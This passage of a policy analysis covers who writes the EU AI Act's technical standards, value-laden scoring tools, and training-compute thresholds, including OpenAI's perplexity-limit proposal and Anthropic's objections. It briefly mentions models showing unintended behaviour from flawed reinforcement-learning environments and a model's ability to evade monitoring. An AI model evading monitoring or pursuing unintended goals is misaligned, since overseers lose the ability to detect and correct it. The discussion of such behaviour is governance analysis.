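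For example, if a hiring tool had a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each applicant, its supplier could truthfully call the risk one in a thousand. If 50,000 people applied each year, the supplier could also truthfully say that the tool was expected to wrongly reject 50 of them. Without a rule on which figure to use, the supplier would have a strong incentive to choose the one that makes the risk look smaller.

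### Who writes the standards

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, do much of the work of turning the Act into specifications. They also develop European standards for products such as toys and lifts. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to such bodies. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the company complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to prove it themselves.

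CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the committee in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%. The group gave the shares of academia and civil society as 16% and 9% in questions to the European Commission (2025).

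In February 2026 the European Commission gave a different count, citing a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ because of who answered the questionnaire or how each side classified consultants. Outsiders can't easily check, since the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics.

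A head count is also a crude measure of influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group that drafts the risk and quality management standards, and a trade-union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, but the environmental coalition seems mostly to observe. The EU funds these groups, but they still find the long process expensive to follow.

The criticism over legitimacy would stand even if committee membership were balanced. A standard on bias or human oversight defines what a fundamental right means in practice, and nobody elected the committee that writes it. In its opinion *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, insists that standards remain technical tools and not cover workers' rights or working conditions. That is hard to achieve for software that hires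 or monitors workers, because a technical limit on its errors affects how employers treat people.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that finished standards form part of EU law and that the public must have access to them. But as the European Ombudsman wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the court has not decided whether the public must also have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it need not, since drafts have no legal effect.

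The Commission defends the system by arguing that companies have most of the detailed technical knowledge needed to draft standards and will be the main users of those standards. It says conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own advisers would exclude every firm that makes AI. It also points to controls on the process. Seven Commission officials observe the committee without a vote, anyone can comment on a finished draft, and governments and the European Parliament can object to an approved standard.

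There is evidence that this control is real. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. It also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's quality-management duty, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense. International management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to the public. If the Commission had accepted the standard, a company might have met its legal duty by managing risks to itself.

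Two of the Commission's criteria for reviewing standards are also in tension, since a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should avoid interpreting the law. A committee can hardly do both for a word like "acceptable", because setting a limit would interpret the law and setting none would let each company choose its own.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into these complaints on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. She examined the Commission's conduct, so her decision doesn't settle whether private committees should make these choices.

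The standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed its high-risk duties. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one, on quality management, in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the *Official Journal*. A quality-management standard mainly covers how a company organises its work, so it leaves the choice between rival fairness metrics to others.

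In October the Commission also proposed to reform the whole standard-setting system. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four and to clarify when "common specifications" may fill a gap. The Commission would issue these specifications itself, so voters could hold someone responsible for them more easily than for a committee's standard. A faster process might also help the civil society groups that struggle to pay for a long one.

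### Scoring tools that show their weights

A technical specification can disclose any value judgements it can't avoid. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) does this for a tool that reads and scores AI policy proposals, and says outright that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible. The tool rates how strongly a text addresses five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each aim has weighted components. Within safety and security, for example, testing counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%.

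Those weights can decide which bill looks better. Suppose one bill scores 80 out of 100 on testing and 20 on whistleblower protection, another scores 60 on both, and they are equal on everything else. With the tool's weights, the first earns 22 points on these two components and the second earns 21. If each component counted for 17.5%, the first would earn 17.5 points and the second would still earn 21.

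As well as disclosing the weights, an analyst can publish the point at which the ranking changes. In this example, the first bill leads only if testing counts for more than twice as much as whistleblower protection. Readers can then decide whether testing matters that much to them, without accepting anyone else's weights. The method becomes unwieldy with many components, and it works only for values that someone has already scored.

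Carvão and colleagues publish their code, so users can substitute their own weights, but the way the team set the original weights is less reassuring. The team interviewed 24 experts, found mostly through personal contacts and referrals, who said the weights felt too abstract to criticise as numbers. It then adjusted the weights, partly by analysing 91 existing policies, so an aim may get a low weight because legislators have neglected it. One expert also warned that rewarding a bill for covering many components could encourage too much intervention.

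Carvão and colleagues stress that the tool measures what a text emphasises, not what the policy would achieve. A bill that requires testing but gives the regulator no money could score as high as one that funds inspectors. The tool is therefore useful for comparing priorities across hundreds of bills, but a high score is not a reason to pass a bill.

### Asking the public

Disclosure doesn't settle who should choose the weights. One proposal is public deliberation, in which a group of citizens hears evidence, discusses it and recommends an answer. Once somebody had explained the alternatives, the group could debate whether innocent people in group A should face four times the chance of a wrong rating, though it couldn't write a test protocol.

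Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) write in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that most attempts at public participation in AI only inform or consult people. They judge AI rules by four questions: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct a mistake. They found that North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but gives those people no right to enforce this.

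They also warn of "legitimacy before protection", the possibility that a government gains trust from a public plan before anyone can challenge its decisions, though they present this as a hypothesis to test. The same could happen with citizens' panels if a standards committee cites a panel's involvement but ignores its advice. Whoever frames the panel's options also has considerable influence over its answer. An agency could limit both problems by inviting rival groups to propose the options and by announcing, before the panel meets, which specification it will adopt for each possible answer.

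## Training-compute thresholds as a test of the four difficulties

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. Such a threshold is about as simple as a technical specification can be, but it still raises all four difficulties with standard analysis. Forecasts of how many models it will cover are very uncertain. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. European governments have disagreed since at least 2025 about updating the number. Choosing any number also implies a judgment about how many dangerous models it is acceptable to miss.

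### What the laws count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. A developer can work it out from its own equipment. Suppose it trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each of which can do 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that speed. The total is

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Outsiders usually have to estimate these inputs, and the count itself is crude. The figures in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* include both initial training and later fine-tuning, but are not adjusted for the precision of each operation.

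Lawmakers had good reasons to choose training compute as the measure. More compute had produced more capable models for years, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The cost of reaching the thresholds also kept most businesses outside the rules. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned, a lawyer, cites a rough estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost $7 million to $10 million and 10^26 cost ten times as much.

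| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | A public transparency report and incident reports, with more duties for large companies |

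Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission classify a model by its tested abilities or its impact, as well as by its training compute. The Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

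California's training-compute total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A California State Assembly committee's analysis stressed that the bill required little of developers who met only the compute threshold. They had to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, but they did not have to meet any particular standard. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those laws with California's.

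California may soon go further. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If those standards use the same definition of a frontier model, an outdated threshold will do more damage, because it will determine who has to make models safer as well as who has to publish a report.

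### How many models will the thresholds cover?

A regulator needs this number to plan its budget. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast it in three steps:

1. They projected the total computing power that companies will use for AI. One estimate of its yearly growth was 3.4-fold and another 6.3-fold. They gave the first three times as much weight, which produced 4.1-fold.
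2. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest had used about 90% of it.

| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
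|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The intervals account for uncertainty in inputs such as the growth rate and the share of compute that goes to the largest model, but they depend on the historical pattern in the third step continuing. If developers start to prefer many medium-sized models to a few huge ones, the true number could fall outside the interval. The forecast also differs from the number of models the law will regulate, because some models will never be on sale in the EU and companies that modify another company's model may acquire duties of their own.

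Nobody can check the forecast properly yet. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models. Any published count for late 2026 would therefore be a minimum. The highest compute estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 94 times the EU threshold.

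The uncertainty matters for staffing. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. With 30 models, the unit would have more than one person per model. With 165, it would have between four and five models per person, and with 306, between eight and nine. A budget set for the low forecast would leave the unit badly short of people if the high one proved correct.

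### The same ability for less compute

As developers improve their data and methods, they need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. It puts models and tests on a single scale, so that even models that were never run on the same test can be compared.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found much slower gains. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The table shows how much compute would be needed to match a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP.

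| Time since the original model | Sixfold gain a year | 1.9-fold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, a model that only just met California's threshold could be matched within two years by one trained with less compute than the EU's threshold. At the slower rate, a matching model would still exceed the EU's threshold after three years. The slower rate probably understates progress on the largest models, because Patel and Han's experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones.

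### Gains that a training count misses

Initial training, or pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. They can also let the finished model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned laws in the United States, Europe and China relied largely on the assumption that better models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. California's definition covers reinforcement learning, but the computing power a model uses while answering is not training compute.

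Some of the operations that do count also add much more ability than others, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which also argues that tools such as web search add ability at deployment. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and beat GPT-4o on one test. It was unclear how a threshold for single models would apply to the combination.

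The strongest evidence that the American threshold is outdated comes from a developer, Anthropic. Its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports that a later clarification confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

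A model trained with less than the threshold of 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under California's law, however capable it is. Anthropic can still be a "frontier developer", because one training run above the threshold is enough to qualify. But the law would not cover a company that built equally capable models without ever crossing the threshold.

### Avoidance or ordinary progress?

Some capable models may fall below a legal threshold because developers design them to avoid it, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. A company could train a large "teacher" model outside Europe, use it to train a smaller "student", and sell only the student in the EU. Harned thinks this might fail because officials can classify the student by its abilities rather than its training compute.

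The other explanation is that developers want to save money and would have become more efficient without any law. The two explanations call for different remedies. Anti-avoidance rules and inspections can deal with companies that split up or relabel their training runs, but they do nothing about better algorithms. To deal with those, a government has to change the threshold or the metric.

An evaluator could tell whether developers are avoiding the threshold or simply need less compute by looking for bunching just below it. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and ordinary business decisions would place 50 models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and another 50 between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. If the evaluator finds 80 in the lower band and 20 in the upper one, developers have probably kept about 30 models below the threshold to avoid it. If the counts fall in both bands, the more likely cause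 is that models in general need less compute. The test requires compute figures for models on both sides of the threshold, which companies often keep private.

The little evidence available points to ordinary progress rather than avoidance. According to the same forum post, many of Anthropic's models used considerably less than 10^26, whereas a company trying to avoid the rule while giving up as little compute as possible would stop just below that threshold. Efficiency had also been improving for years before any of these laws existed. The compute evidence covers only Anthropic, so it can't rule out avoidance by other companies.

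### Europe's argument over 10^25

The EU threshold reflects the technology of 2023. The Commission can change it by delegated act, which avoids rewriting the whole law, and Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary".

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption that a model is risky. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

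In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, published in November, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) urged the EU's AI Office to reconsider the role of compute thresholds, which they thought could quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters, though the three wrote in a personal capacity. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it within months. The Commission appears to have made no change by early December.

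This looks more like disagreement than lock-in. The threshold is legally easy to change, and nobody has shown that it has become harder to change. But companies value a stable threshold when they plan a training run, so some switching costs may be building up.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the threshold could serve either of two purposes. One is to cover every model with a dangerous level of ability, in which case the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching what 10^25 FLOP could do in 2023 would take only 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP by 2026. The other purpose is to cover the most advanced models, in which case the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, so the threshold would now be about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The two results differ by a factor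 of 17,000, or about 500 if efficiency improves at the slower rate of 1.9-fold a year. Article 51 gives some support to both purposes, since updates should reflect "the state of the art" and take account of "algorithmic improvements".

Either purpose leaves a trade-off between missed dangers and needless burdens, which is the problem of inductive risk. Suppose a threshold of 10^25 covers 120 models, nine of them dangerous, while 10^26 covers 40 models, six of them dangerous. If compliance costs €2 million per model, raising the threshold saves €160 million but leaves three more dangerous models outside the rules. The change is worthwhile only if the rules would have prevented less than about €53 million of harm, on average, from each of those three. A minister who calls the higher threshold "proportionate" is judging both that the harm is below that figure and that savings for developers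 justify a risk that may fall on anyone.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute is still useful despite these problems. A developer can calculate it before a model exists, and an inspector can compare the result with records of chips and electricity. Laboratories don't have to agree on a test first. Epoch AI criticizes compute-based policies but concludes that they still have important advantages over many alternatives.

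Suppose developers release 5,000 models in a year and a thorough safety assessment of each costs €500,000. Assessing all of them would cost €2.5 billion. If only 100 are above the compute threshold, assessing just those would cost €50 million. A threshold that saves this much can be worth having even if many of the models above it are harmless, because the assessment can clear them.

The filter can't correct the opposite mistake, which is to miss a dangerous model. If two of the year's dangerous models are below the threshold, nobody will assess them unless officials have another way to find them. The EU's power to classify smaller models is meant for such cases, but a unit of 36 people has to learn about a model before it can use that power. The defence of compute is therefore strongest for a threshold that triggers inexpensive duties and is backed by regular checks on models below it, and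 weak if every model below the threshold is treated as safe.

### Relative thresholds, ability and company size

One simple alternative is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of that run, with the number staying stable until 2028, which would make a regulator's workload easier to plan. But one company's very large run could remove other companies' models from the rules without making those models any safer. If GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is the largest run, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and many of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it.

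Tests of ability come closer than compute thresholds to measuring what lawmakers care about. If a model can help someone design a biological weapon, the number of operations used to train it matters little. However, a developer has to build at least part of a model before anyone can test it, and Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months. A law that names a single test would therefore need frequent amendment. With their method of linking tests, a regulator could instead set the threshold on the common scale and replace the tests underneath it, though someone would still have to decide which abilities the scale includes.

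California considers company size as well as training compute. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The National Law Review notes that the law's most demanding obligations fall on this group. Revenue is easy to check and indicates who can afford compliance, but it is poor evidence of danger. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a model as capable as any and have only the lighter duties. The department must also review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, while the EU has left the timing of such a review open.

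### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text, a measure that automatically accounts for better training methods (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

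Two models with the same loss count as equal on this measure even if one took a tenth of the compute to train. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

Pachocki wants companies to set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, then called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step up. This is a stricter use of thresholds than in existing laws, which impose duties when a threshold is crossed but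 do not require a halt.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes in detail.

- **Loss omits what a model learns after pretraining.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
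- **Developers can worsen the number cheaply.** A change in training could raise a model's loss without making the model less able.
- **A limit could push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this method is more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection is strong against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already pointed out this weakness and asked for other measurements too. The third objection describes a kind of feedback that standard analysis tends to leave out. Anthropic's incidents show that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but not how much more of it companies would do under a limit, given that they already have strong commercial reasons to use it.

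Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the second objection with a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen et al. also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit applied, and that anyone who later broke it could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could improve.

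Along with loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but harder to measure. Both companies also sell the models that any limit would restrict, so neither is a neutral judge of the metric.

### What an evaluator should have measured from the start

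The EU's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. An evaluation designed before then would have stated which of the two purposes the threshold served, and then collected four kinds of data every year:

- The abilities of a random sample of models on both sides of the threshold, measured with the same tests. This would show how many dangerous models the threshold misses and how many harmless ones it covers.
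- The training compute of every model above a tenth of the threshold, reported in confidence. This would reveal bunching, and supply the count that is missing for 2026.
- The least compute with which any developer has matched a fixed reference model. A tenfold fall could automatically trigger a review.
- What companies in the scheme spent, which flaws they found and fixed, and how much of this they had already been doing.

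Testing a random sample of models below the threshold would give only limited reassurance. If officials tested 50 and found none dangerous, they could say with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of all models below the threshold were dangerous. If there were 400 such models, more than 20 could be dangerous. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean tests. Officials would therefore do better to concentrate on widely used models just below the threshold, while keeping a small random sample to check for dangers elsewhere.

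The Commission could start collecting most of this now. It can no longer observe how developers behaved before the duties applied, so it would have to reconstruct that from company records, if the companies kept them.
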